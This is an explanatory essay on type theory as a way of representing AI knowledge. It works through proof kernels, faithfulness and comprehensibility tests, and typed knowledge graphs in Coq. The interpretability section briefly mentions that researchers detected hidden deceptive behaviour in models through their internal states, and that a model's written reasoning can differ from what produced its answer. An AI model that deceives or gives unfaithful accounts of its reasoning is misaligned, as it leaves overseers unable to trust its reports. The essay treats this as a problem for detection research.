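# Type theory as a representation of knowledge in AI systems, and whether it makes learned knowledge easier to inspect

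## Types, terms and proofs

Type theory is a branch of logic and computer science that studies formal languages in which every expression has a type, which determines where the expression can be used. For example, a sentence or a list can't be used where a formula requires a number. Many programming languages use types to catch mistakes before a program runs, and several programs that check mathematical proofs use a much richer version of the same idea.

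Some researchers in artificial intelligence propose that an AI system should hold its knowledge, or state its reasoning, in a typed language. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of statements. In a typed language, the knowledge would consist of separate entries, each of which a program could check, and a conclusion would come with its justification. Proponents infer that such a system would be more transparent and easier to verify. Few studies have measured whether people can inspect learned knowledge in this form, so the argument depends heavily on what a typed entry is and what a successful check establishes.

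Many of the proposals draw on intuitionistic type theory, which the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed in the early 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) presents it both as a logic for constructive mathematics and as a programming language in which every program terminates. Martin-Löf's 1971 version contained a type of all types, from which Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in 1972, as Constable recounts in *The Triumph of Types*. The repaired theory instead has a hierarchy of universes, each a member of the next and none a member of itself.

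Relatives of this theory underlie three widely used proof assistants, programs in which a person writes a formal proof and the machine checks it. Coq, now called Rocq, began at the French institute INRIA in the 1980s. Agda follows a reformulation that Martin-Löf proposed in 1986. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its current major version, Lean 4, was officially released in 2023, according to course slides by Broekhoff (2025).

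### Judgements and simple types

The basic statement of type theory is the judgement a : A, which means that a is a term of type A. A term is an expression that belongs to a type. So 3 : ℕ is a judgement, with ℕ for the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Most judgements depend on assumptions about variables, and the list of these assumptions, the context, stands to the left of the sign ⊢:

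```
x : ℕ, y : ℕ  ⊢  x + y : ℕ
```

In words, if x and y are natural numbers, then x + y is also a natural number. The theory has three other forms of judgement: that an expression is a well-formed type, that two types are equal, and that two terms of the same type are equal.

Simple types are built from a few basic ones, such as ℕ and Bool, the type of the two truth values. The function type A → B contains the functions that take a term of A and return a term of B, and two rules govern it. If b has type B on the assumption x : A, then λx. b, the function that sends x to b, has type A → B. If f : A → B and a : A, then f a, which is f applied to a, has type B. The function λx. x + 1 therefore has type ℕ → ℕ. Applying it to 3 gives a natural number, but applying it to the truth value "true" breaks the second rule, so a type checker, the program that decides whether a term has the type its author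 claims, rejects the expression without running it. A function of two arguments has a type with two arrows, such as ℕ → ℕ → ℕ for addition.

If a : A and b : B, then the pair (a, b) has type A × B, and two projection functions recover its parts. The sum type A + B contains the terms of A and the terms of B, each labeled with the side it came from.

### Types that mention values

In a simply typed language, List ℕ is the type of all lists of natural numbers. The function that returns the first item of a list has type List ℕ → ℕ, so the type checker lets it be applied to the empty list, which has no first item. A type for lists of a particular length would prevent this. In *Foundations*, a survey of the logics behind proof assistants, Avigad (2021) explains that simple type theory cannot provide such a type because its types can take other types as parameters, but not objects such as a number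 n. Dependent type theory allows this through dependent types, which are types that mention a value.

Write Vec n for the type of lists of exactly n natural numbers. Three declarations are enough for an example:

```
nil  : Vec 0
cons : Πn:ℕ. ℕ → Vec n → Vec (n + 1)
head : Πn:ℕ. Vec (n + 1) → ℕ
```

The empty list is nil, the function cons puts a number in front of a list, and head returns the first item. The dependent function type Πx:A. B contains functions that take an argument x of type A and return a result of type B, where B may depend on x. If f : Πx:A. B and a : A, then f a has type B with a substituted for x. If B does not mention x, Πx:A. B is the ordinary function type A → B.

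Take the claim that cons 1 7 (cons 0 4 nil), which is the list 7, 4, has type Vec 2. The checker can work from the inside out:

1. By its declaration, nil has type Vec 0.
2. With 0 for n, cons 0 has type ℕ → Vec 0 → Vec (0 + 1). The next two arguments fit, since 4 : ℕ and nil : Vec 0. The result has type Vec (0 + 1), and 0 + 1 computes to 1.
3. With 1 for n, cons 1 has type ℕ → Vec 1 → Vec (1 + 1). The arguments fit again: 7 : ℕ, and the inner list has type Vec 1.
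4. The whole term has type Vec (1 + 1), and the claim was Vec 2. The checker computes 1 + 1, gets 2 and accepts.

Now take the claim that head 0 nil has type ℕ, in other words that the empty list has a first item:

1. With 0 for n, head 0 has type Vec (0 + 1) → ℕ, which computes to Vec 1 → ℕ.
2. The argument nil has type Vec 0.
3. The checker compares Vec 1 with Vec 0. Neither number computes any further and the two differ, so it rejects the term.

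No other choice of n would help, because n + 1 is never 0. (In practice users seldom write these length arguments by hand. A proof assistant has a component called the elaborator that fills in what it can infer.)

Both checks involved computation inside the types, but computation can't establish every equation. For variables m and n, it can't turn m + n into n + m, and showing that the two are always equal takes a proof by induction. A checker therefore treats Vec (m + n) and Vec (n + m) as different types, and the user has to supply the proof and use it to convert a list from one type to the other. Checkers are designed this way, Avigad explains, because type checking would be undecidable if every provable equation counted as a match between types. Any piece of mathematics might then affect whether a term is well typed, and no program could check types in all cases.

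The terms of the dependent pair type Σx:A. B are pairs (a, b) in which a has type A and b has type B with a in place of x. A function that deletes the zeros from a list needs such a type for its result, since the length of the remaining list depends on the data. Its result type is Σm:ℕ. Vec m, and for the list 7, 0, 4 it returns the number 2 and the list 7, 4. The type checker would reject 3 paired with the same list.

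### Propositions as types

Intuitionistic type theory also treats each proposition as a type, whose terms are the proofs of that proposition. In *Type theory and its meaning explanations*, Sterling (2015) states the underlying idea in terms of knowledge: to know that P is a proposition is to know what would count as a direct verification of P. The familiar logical words are then expressed by the types already introduced, plus one type that has no terms.

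| Statement | Type | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A × B | a proof of A together with a proof of B |
| A or B | A + B | a proof of one of the two, with a label for which |
| A implies B | A → B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| for all x in A, B(x) | Πx:A. B(x) | a function that takes each x in A to a proof of B(x) |
| there exists x in A with B(x) | Σx:A. B(x) | a particular a in A together with a proof of B(a) |
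| false | ∅, the empty type | nothing; there is no such proof |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through division with remainder. The theorem is that for any m and n with m greater than 0, there are a quotient q and a remainder r, smaller than m, such that mq + r = n. As a type it reads:

```
Πm,n:ℕ. (m > 0) → Σq,r:ℕ. (m·q + r = n) × (m > r)
```

A proof of the division theorem is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that the first exceeds 0. For 5 and 17, it returns the quotient 3, the remainder 2, a proof that 5·3 + 2 = 17 and a proof that 5 > 2. The proof of the equation is refl, type theory's basic proof of any equation of the form a = a, which applies here because both sides compute to 17. If the quotient were given as 4, the equation would become 22 = 17, which refl does not prove, so the checker would reject the term. A term of this type is therefore both a proof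 of the theorem and a program that divides.

Type theory defines "not A" as the function type A → ∅, where ∅ is the empty type. A refutation of A is then a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of falsehood. Since ∅ has no terms, such a method can exist only if A has none either. Another rule produces a term of any type from a term of ∅. This does no harm in mathematics, but in a knowledge base it means that a single contradiction among the entries makes everything provable.

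In classical logic, every proposition is true or false, so "A or not A" holds whether or not anyone has proved or refuted A. Under the table's definitions, however, a proof of "A or not A" must be either a proof of A or a refutation of A, labelled to show which, and nobody has either for an unsettled conjecture. A general proof of the law would be a program that takes any proposition and returns a proof or a refutation, and by Gödel's results no such program exists even for arithmetic. Intuitionistic logic therefore leaves the law unproved, without refuting it or adding a third truth value.

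Similarly, A implies "not not A", but the converse does not hold in general. Given a proof a of A, applying any refutation f of A to a gives a term of ∅, so λf. f a is a proof of "not not A". The converse would require a proof of A, and a function that refutes refutations of A does not contain one.

Mathematicians who want classical reasoning can add the law of excluded middle to a dependent type theory as an axiom, that is, a constant that has the right type but no rule for computing with it. Broekhoff describes Lean as having a "constructive core, classical community". A constructive proof that something exists contains an example or a program that finds one. A proof that uses the axiom may contain neither, which is a drawback for anyone who values explicit justification.

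### What a type checker guarantees

When a checker accepts a : A in a context, it has established that a obeys the rules for terms of type A, given the assumptions in the context and the constants that users have declared. If A is a proposition, a is a proof of it from those assumptions. The dependence on assumptions matters much more for facts about the world than in pure mathematics, where the assumptions are few and well known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loves(x, y) is a type for any two people x and y, and p : Loves(John, Mary) means that John loves Mary. Somebody has to declare p, because no calculation produces it. The checker can then confirm that John and Mary are people and that every later use of p fits its type, but it cannot determine whether John loves Mary.

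Users need to trust only a small part of a proof assistant, whatever the subject of the proof. Every proof ends up as a term, and a separate component, the kernel, checks that term. Nearly all of the software, including the search procedures, notation, libraries and interface, can therefore be faulty without affecting the verdict. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of a verification project in Lean, notes that if automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The same holds for proofs written by a language model. The kernel can be small because it checks a small language. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) describes an abstract version of Lean's language with six kinds of expression: variables, universes, named constants, function application, λ-functions and Π types. Rules for data types such as ℕ are added to these.

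A small kernel can still contain mistakes. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a kernel error that allows proofs of false statements, and exploiting one can produce a certified proof of the proposition False. According to Carneiro, nobody reported such a bug in the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history, but Lean 4 extended the kernel to improve performance, and some soundness bugs got in. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July record one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, or of any other theorem.

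The usual remedy is a second checker written by a different author. Carneiro's checker can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original. He also began to prove it correct, but in 2024 several properties he needed were still conjectures, including that any two types of the same term are equal. An earlier proof of his had contained an error. An independent checker helps, but it may not catch every error. According to Lean's notes on a separate bug, one such checker, nanoda, accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel.

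To check a proof, a program goes through an existing term and compares types at each step, as in the list examples. This can take a long time if the types contain heavy computations, but in Martin-Löf's theory it always ends with a yes or a no. Finding a proof means constructing a term from its type alone, and no procedure can do this for every provable proposition and also report failure for the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin-Löf himself noted that the logic of judgements that display their proof is decidable, while the logic of judgements that merely assert truth is not.

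On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A day later, the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run several independent checkers on it, including two that they said had been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Yet the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the argument, as International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is an awkward example for the hope that typed knowledge will be easier to inspect, because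 even the people who checked the proof could not follow all of it.

### Simple, dependent and gradual typing, and description logic

"Typed" covers languages of very different strength, and a claim about one need not carry over to another.

Simple type theory keeps types and objects separate, so a list's type cannot include its length, although a user can still state and prove that a given list has length 2. The theory is the basis of proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, usually with classical logic.

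Dependent type theory, the basis of Coq, Agda and Lean, lets types mention values and expresses propositions and their proofs in the same language as data. This makes the theory more expressive but also more complicated. Types can contain computations, and users must sometimes prove that two types match.

Gradual typing lets a programmer leave parts of a program without types. The type checker accepts those parts, and the running program tests values when they pass from an untyped part into a typed one. The check before the program runs therefore covers only the typed parts, and errors in the untyped parts appear during use, if at all.

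Description logics underlie OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. Most of them are fragments of first-order logic small enough for a program to decide what follows from a set of statements. The user describes classes, relations and individuals, and a reasoner works out which individuals belong to which classes. Nobody has to write a proof, and the language has no terms that stand for proofs. Declarations also work differently from types. If an ontology includes the rule that only people own things and someone enters a stone as an owner, the reasoner concludes that the stone is a person, unless another entry rules that out. A type checker would reject the entry.

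## What it would take for types to make knowledge inspectable

A type checker that rejects a stone as an owner keeps one kind of mistake out of a knowledge base. But a person inspecting the knowledge base wants to know what the system treats as true and why it gives the answers it does. A system can be transparent in one sense of the word but not in others.

### Traceability, faithfulness and comprehensibility

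A conclusion is traceable if someone can follow it back to the entries and rules that produced it. In type theory, the proof term makes this possible because it names the declared facts and earlier results the proof uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. For a knowledge base to be faithful in this sense, the entries an inspector sees must be the ones that produce the system's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an interpretation, and complain that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,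 because the judge will mistake it for the model's real reasoning.

An entry is comprehensible if a person can say what it means and predict what follows from it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes understandability as orthogonal to faithfulness, so an explanation can reflect a model accurately and still be of no use to its reader.

Each property can occur alone, as a hypothetical bank can show. Suppose the bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and also keeps a typed knowledge base of 40,000 machine-generated entries with names like q1783. After each refusal, a program searches the knowledge base for a proof that the applicant is a bad risk, and files the proof. An auditor can trace the conclusion that the applicant is a bad risk to the entries used to prove it. But the network does not use the knowledge base, so deleting half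 the entries would not change any loan decision. Nobody can say what q1783 means, either.

Now suppose the bank shows the auditor the 500 numbers inside the network from which its last step calculates the decision. Changing them changes the decision, so they are a faithful representation. But the bank has no record of how the applicant's details led to these numbers, and nobody knows what the 212th one stands for. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) similarly points out that an explanation consisting of a long list of numerical features can be accurate even if no expert can interpret it.

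Finally, suppose that every refused applicant gets a letter explaining that the bank does not lend to people whose debts exceed half their yearly income. Anyone can understand this rule and work out whom it excludes. However, a language model wrote the letter by imitating loan officers' old letters, while the network decided mainly by postcode. The letter is comprehensible, but it is neither faithful nor traceable to any stored rule. Real systems have similarly used a separate component that learns from human explanations how to write new ones. Jacovi and Goldberg note that nothing guarantees that these explanations are faithful.

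### Tests of inspection

A program can test traceability by checking the proof and listing the entries it cites, but testing faithfulness requires intervening in the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, proposes measures that also apply to a knowledge base. To measure necessity, researchers disable the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour and record how much of it disappears. To measure sufficiency, they disable everything else and record how much of the behaviour remains. In a knowledge base, they could delete the entries cited in a proof and run the system again. An unchanged answer would not show that the proof was unfaithful, though, because the system may be able to reach the same conclusion another way.

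Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an interpretation is faithful would already understand the model. They also don't accept better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, because a single counterexample refutes any claim of perfect faithfulness.

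Testing comprehensibility, by contrast, requires human readers. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) based their test on school reading comprehension exercises. A participant studies a short logic program and then answers questions about it. In one example, the relation p1 holds between a parent and a child, and p holds between X and Y if some Z is a child of X and a parent of Y. John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother. A reader who notices that p means "grandparent" can see at once that it holds between John and Harry.

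They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people from a given population can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They record study time separately. Under this definition, comprehensibility depends on the population, so a proof that logicians find easy may be incomprehensible to a bank's auditors. They also warn that machine-produced formal proofs could be far from explanations people can understand.

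Interpretability researchers more often use simulation tests, in which a person predicts what the system will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds. In the forward test, participants saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation before predicting.

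These tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason, so their design matters. Hase and Bansal never tested people on the examples that came with explanations, because an explanation can reveal the answer. They included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed just by solving the task themselves. They also required an answer to every question and measured each gain against the first round.

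The 32 undergraduates in the study gave over 2,100 responses about two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted people's income from census-style records. Of five explanation methods, only LIME, which approximates the model near a given input by a simple weighted sum, clearly helped on the income task. Participants had averaged 71 per cent accuracy on that task before seeing explanations, and LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. No method clearly helped on the reviews. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a good reason not to measure comprehensibility by asking people whether they understand.

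Muggleton and colleagues mark an answer against the program the person has read, whereas Hase and Bansal, in their simulation tests, mark it against the model's behaviour. Someone who reads the bank's letter would do perfectly if asked what the stated rule implies, but badly if asked whom the bank will refuse. A poor score on a simulation test may therefore mean that the reader misunderstood the representation or that the representation is unfaithful. Asking the same readers both kinds of question would help to separate these explanations.

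Prior knowledge is another problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, in place of human participants, to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, where always giving the objectively correct label would have scored 50 per cent. When the researchers hid the class names, the best "explanation" was one that merely revealed them. The study did not test people, but a person could take the same shortcuts with a typed knowledge base. Anyone who sees an entry named Grandparent can answer questions about grandparents without reading its definition. A good test would include entries whose definitions differ from what their names suggest.

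### Six premises

The argument that types make learned knowledge inspectable depends on several claims that different kinds of evidence could support or refute. The list below is a reconstruction and does not come from any of the proposals.

1. *Type checking makes entries well-formed and conclusions traceable.* The entry Owes(Ana, 3000) passes only if Ana is a person and 3000 is an amount, and any conclusion about Ana comes with its proof term.
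2. *Typed languages can express uncertain and conflicting knowledge without losing these benefits.* Two normally reliable records may give different figures for Ana's income. Since a contradiction makes everything provable, even absurd conclusions could then have traceable proofs.
3. *A machine can learn such structures from data.* If experts have to write all the entries, people may be able to inspect them, but what they inspect is the experts' knowledge and not what a machine has learned.
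4. *The typed structures produce the system's behaviour.* Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof even when a system was designed that way. Researchers had described attention, the mechanism by which many networks weigh parts of their input, as inherently interpretable, until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.
5. *The symbols mean what the inspector takes them to mean.* A learned type called Creditworthy might in fact pick out customers with old accounts. Type checking would go through in exactly the same way under either name.
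6. *People can read the structures at the size they reach.* The AI researcher Donald Michie spoke of a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the class of programs whose demands on memory and computation suit human understanding. Ten entries may fall within the window when 100,000 do not.

Type checking makes knowledge traceable, provided that it still works when knowledge is uncertain or conflicting. Faithfulness depends on whether the typed structures drive the system's behaviour, and comprehensibility depends on both the meaning and the size of those structures. These properties are independent, so achieving one doesn't make up for lacking another. A mathematical proof can establish that a typed language has well-behaved rules, but it can't show that bank auditors will understand 100,000 entries.

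A system may still be useful if some of the premises fail. If the knowledge base is too large for people to read, a program can search it for forbidden entries, although people then do not inspect it themselves. If a neural network makes the decisions, a separate typed knowledge base can still flag decisions that break a stated rule, but nobody has inspected what the network learned.

### Easier than what?

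A claim that types make knowledge easier to inspect needs a comparison. The obvious candidates are untyped symbolic knowledge, plain language, and neural network weights studied after training.

The family program in Muggleton's example represents knowledge symbolically without types, in Prolog, a logic programming language that does not require type declarations. A reader can still trace an answer back to its rules and facts. To find out what types add, researchers would have to give one group of readers the knowledge with types and another group the same knowledge without them. If both groups could inspect it equally well, the symbols and the logic, rather than the types, would explain why it is inspectable.

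People can read a plain-language sentence such as "Ana owes 3,000 euros" without training in logic. But sentences can be ambiguous, a program can't reliably determine what follows from them, and a language model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

Proponents who call typed knowledge more transparent are usually comparing it with neural networks. A typed system might well be easier to inspect than a network, but that result would not show whether types or symbols in general made the difference. The size of the task matters too. Fifty rules about loans are easier to inspect than a network that can discuss any subject, partly because the rules do much less. A fair comparison would use systems that perform the same task about equally well, and give similar readers the same amount of time to inspect them.

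Barez and colleagues define a suitable measure called explanation utility, which is the share of a system's outputs that people predict correctly with an explanation minus the share they predict correctly without one. Suppose readers correctly predict 60 per cent of the bank's decisions unaided, 75 per cent with a plain-language account and 80 per cent with typed entries. The utilities are 15 and 20 points, so typed entries improve on plain language by 5 points, much less than their 20-point improvement over no explanation. Orgad and colleagues similarly complain that interpretability researchers often compare new methods only with one another and leave out simpler alternatives.

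### Neural networks studied after training

By 2026, researchers could read only part of what a trained network represents. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Other methods trace how features interact to produce a behaviour, or translate internal states into words. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce. Its readings are single tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so "photo" might be part of "photoperiodism" or something else.

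Researchers have used a model's internal states to detect hidden deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests missed. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed such states in a safety audit of Claude.

Existing methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that may not compute things in the same way as the original, so the original may have a feature for deception even if researchers find none in the autoencoder. Even careful explanations have needed revision. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A 2024 study described it as incomplete, and a 2025 study found both accounts incomplete. Computing time is also an obstacle, since one method for tracing features across layers can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller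 than the leading models.

Simpler methods often do as well or better. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at steering a model's output. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from tools for reading internal states, compared with testing behaviour alone.

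## Knowledge bases written in dependent type theory

Hand-written knowledge bases are the easiest place to test whether type checking makes entries well-formed and conclusions traceable, because their writers know what they meant by each entry and no machine has to learn anything.

### A family in Coq

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sasha, has father, Barack". Search engines and question-answering systems use such graphs. On the web, the standard format for these triples is RDF, and the standard query language is SPARQL. In *Dependently Typed Knowledge Graphs*, Lai, Ng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the basic functions of both in the proof assistant Coq. Their main concern was provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from. For example, a graph may contain the claim that Barack Obama is Malia's father without showing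 whether it comes from a birth certificate or an inference from her mother's marriage.

Their example has four people and three facts:

```
barack, michelle, malia, sasha : Person

witness_hmb : HusbandOf michelle barack
witness_mmm : MotherOf malia michelle
witness_fsb : FatherOf sasha barack
```

Person is an enumerated type, so its definition lists all its terms, which in this example are four people. HusbandOf, MotherOf and FatherOf are dependent types that take two people and represent the claim that the second is the husband, mother or father of the first. Each relation therefore yields 16 types, one for every ordered pair of people, and here only one of the 16 has a term. Lai and colleagues call that term a witness because it justifies the claim.

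### Queries as types

To ask who Sasha's father is, the user defines a type whose terms would be answers. Lai and colleagues use a record type, which is a dependent pair type with names for its parts:

```
FatherSasha = Σfather:Person. FatherOf sasha father
```

A term of this type contains a person together with a witness that this person is Sasha's father. The user then asks Coq to prove that FatherSasha has a term, and Coq finds one in two steps:

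1. A tactic, which is a command that breaks a goal into smaller ones, observes the form of the record. What remains is to find a term of FatherOf sasha ?father, where the question mark stands for a person still to be found.
2. Another tactic tries the witnesses in the definition of FatherOf. The term witness_fsb fits if ?father is barack.

Coq then prints the finished term:

```
father       := barack
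proof_father := witness_fsb
```

The user can extract barack from this record or pass the whole record to another query.

Malia's father is harder to find, because the knowledge base has no entry for him. Lai and colleagues define a composite query, Father' malia, that looks for the husband of Malia's mother. Its first field asks for Malia's mother, and its second field asks for the husband of whoever fills the first. Coq fills the first field with michelle and witness_mmm, which turns the second into a search for Michelle's husband. Written out in full, the resulting term is:

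```
mother' := { mother  := michelle, proof_mother  := witness_mmm }
father' := { husband := barack,   proof_husband := witness_hmb }
```

A reader can trace the answer through the term to two entries and the assumption that a mother's husband is the child's father. For a child with a stepfather, the same query might return the wrong man, but the term would show why.

### Advantages over RDF

Lai and colleagues consider enforced types the biggest advantage of their approach. An RDF user can declare that the father relation holds between people, but RDF still accepts a triple in which the city of Chicago has Barack as its father. Coq rejects the equivalent entry because chicago is not a term of Person. Lai and colleagues also give an algorithm that converts RDF graphs into typed ones. It succeeds only if every entity has a class and every triple respects the declared classes, so running it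 can also reveal errors in the RDF data.

SHACL, a web standard from 2017, also provides this protection by letting a program check an RDF graph against conditions such as "only people have fathers". Comparing dependent types with plain RDF therefore shows the value of enforcing constraints, which doesn't require type theory.

Dependent type theory also lets one fact have several witnesses. FatherOf sasha barack could contain witness_BC for a birth certificate and witness_DNA for a DNA test. The query for Sasha's father would then have two different answers, although both name Barack. An RDF triple is either present or absent, and a user has to add further triples about it to record its sources.

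Finally, answers come with explanations. In Coq, the record type makes the witnesses part of the answer, so nobody can leave them out, and the type checker confirms that they fit together. A SPARQL user could see the same chain of people by asking for Malia's mother along with her father, but the query doesn't have to include the mother. Lai and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. It demonstrates these features on three facts and doesn't measure whether people find the answers easier to inspect.

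### How missing facts become false

The same definitions also support a conclusion that their authors presumably did not want. Coq can prove that Barack is not Malia's father:

1. Suppose that t is a term of FatherOf malia barack.
2. The definition of FatherOf contains only one witness, witness_fsb, so t must be witness_fsb.
3. But witness_fsb has type FatherOf sasha barack, so malia and sasha would have to be the same person.
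4. The definition of Person lists malia and sasha separately, and Coq can prove that separately listed terms differ.

No possible t remains, so this argument by cases gives a refutation, which is a function of type FatherOf malia barack → ∅. A similar argument shows that Sasha has no mother, because the only entry under MotherOf is about Malia.

Coq can do this because Lai and colleagues use inductive definitions. Such a definition lists every way to construct a term of a type, and Coq assumes that there are no others. This is very useful in mathematics, where proofs by induction on the natural numbers depend on every natural number being either 0 or the successor of another. But a list of facts about a family is complete only if somebody has made sure that it is.

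Lai and colleagues point out that FatherOf malia barack has no witness, even though one could deduce the relation, and they say that relations without witnesses count as false. Their composite query returns Barack as Malia's father, but one can also prove that the direct query has no answer. These results conflict as answers to the same question, but they don't contradict each other in Coq, because the composite query's answer has type Father' malia, a different type from FatherOf malia barack. One of the paper's examples compares Sasha's father with the result of a direct query for Malia's father, which the listed definitions can't supply.

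An obvious repair is to add the missing rule that the husband of x's mother is the father of x. The author should add it to the definition of FatherOf, as a second way to construct a witness. The argument by cases then has to cover the new possibility, and the refutation fails. If the rule is instead a separate assumption, it produces a term of FatherOf malia barack, but the refutation above still works. Together they give a term of ∅, from which any proposition follows.

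| How the author defines FatherOf | Can Coq prove that Barack is Malia's father? | Can Coq refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive definition with only Sasha's entry | no | yes |
| The same definition, with the rule as a separate assumption | yes | yes, so everything is provable |
| Inductive definition that includes the rule | yes | no |
| Declared constants, without an inductive definition or the rule | no | no |

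In the last row, the author declares FatherOf and witness_fsb as constants without claiming that the list is complete. This is an open-world reading, in which a missing fact is unknown, rather than false as it would be under a closed-world reading. RDF and description logics use the open-world reading, so converting an RDF graph into inductive definitions changes its meaning. Coq can then refute any triple that nobody entered, unless it follows from a rule in the definitions.

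Neither reading suits all knowledge. If an airline's passenger list is complete, a person whose name is missing is not a passenger, but an open-world system could never establish this. If a bank lists only the loans it knows about, a closed definition would still prove that Ana has no other debts. The type checker can't check whether a list is complete, so an inspector has to know both which facts a relation contains and which reading it uses. The definition of Person raises the same problem, because it lets Coq prove that only four people exist. Adding a fifth could invalidate any earlier proof that covered the four one by one.

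### Witnesses as labels

The witnesses in the family example also contain less information than their names suggest. The term witness_fsb is a bare constant with no document, date or author inside it, and Lai and colleagues describe such witnesses as "atomic objects". Coq would accept witness_DNA even if the person who added it had never seen a DNA test. The type checker distinguishes witness_DNA from witness_BC only by name.

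An author could put more information into the witness. For example, a constructor could require a birth certificate whose contents match the claim:

```
by_certificate : Πx,y:Person. Πc:Certificate.
                 (child c = x) → (father c = y) → FatherOf x y
```

Suppose a certificate is a record with a registration number, a child and a father. A witness would then include the number, which an auditor could look up, and the type checker would reject a certificate for Malia as evidence about Sasha. But somebody still has to copy the certificate into the knowledge base, and the type checker can't compare the copy with the paper original. More detailed types let the checker verify more, but people still have to take some of the knowledge base on trust.

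Type checking makes the composite answer traceable, but only back to what a person entered, and the most important evidence lies outside the knowledge base.

### Data that carry their own proofs

In *KOS-TL (Knowledge Operation System Type Logic)*, Peng (2026) proposes a design for systems that run factories, banks and similar operations. Every item of knowledge is a term of a dependent pair type Σd:D. P(d), where d is a piece of data and P(d) is a condition on it, so data can enter the knowledge base only with a proof that they satisfy their condition.

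One of Peng's examples is a safe temperature reading, which consists of the number 25 and two proofs. The first proof shows that 25 lies between a lower and an upper limit, and the system can calculate this. The second is a proof of is_unit_Celsius(25), which says that the number is a temperature in Celsius, and it has to come from a declaration. This condition is odd because it applies to the number and not to the sensor that produced it, so the same proof would fit a 25 from a sensor that reports in Fahrenheit.

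Another example concerns production batches that have passed inspection:

```
QualifiedBatch = Σb:BatchID. Σr:Result. (r = Pass)
```

Peng argues that the system will reject a batch that failed, because Failure = Pass has no proof. But nothing in this type connects the result r to the batch b. If batch b17 failed, the term (b17, (Pass, refl)) still has type QualifiedBatch, since refl proves that Pass = Pass. The program that enters the data might always copy r from the right inspection report, but then that program provides the protection, and the type does not. A better definition would be

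```
QualifiedBatch = Σb:BatchID. (inspection b = Pass)
```

where inspection is a function that returns the recorded result for each batch. Now no term exists for b17. The original mistake is easy to miss, even in a definition of one line. Each entry would pass the type checker and come with a proof, and an inspector would notice the problem only by reading the type itself.

### Events as checked changes

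Peng's main complaint about description logics is that they describe a fixed state of the world, whereas a bank or a factory needs to know which operations are permissible and what they change. In KOS-TL, the system's state consists of its current facts, a logical clock and a queue of events. An event has five parts: its arguments, a precondition, an operation, a postcondition and a proof that the precondition holds. Suppose that account A contains 1,000 euros, account B contains 500, and a customer wants to transfer 200 from A to B. The system handles the event as follows:

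1. It takes the event from the front of the queue.
2. It checks the proof of the precondition, which requires that A contains at least 200 euros and that the bank has verified A's identity.
3. It applies the operation and obtains a candidate state with 800 euros in A and 700 in B.
4. It checks the postcondition, which requires the total to remain the same.
5. It saves the new state, along with a record of the old state, the event and the new state.

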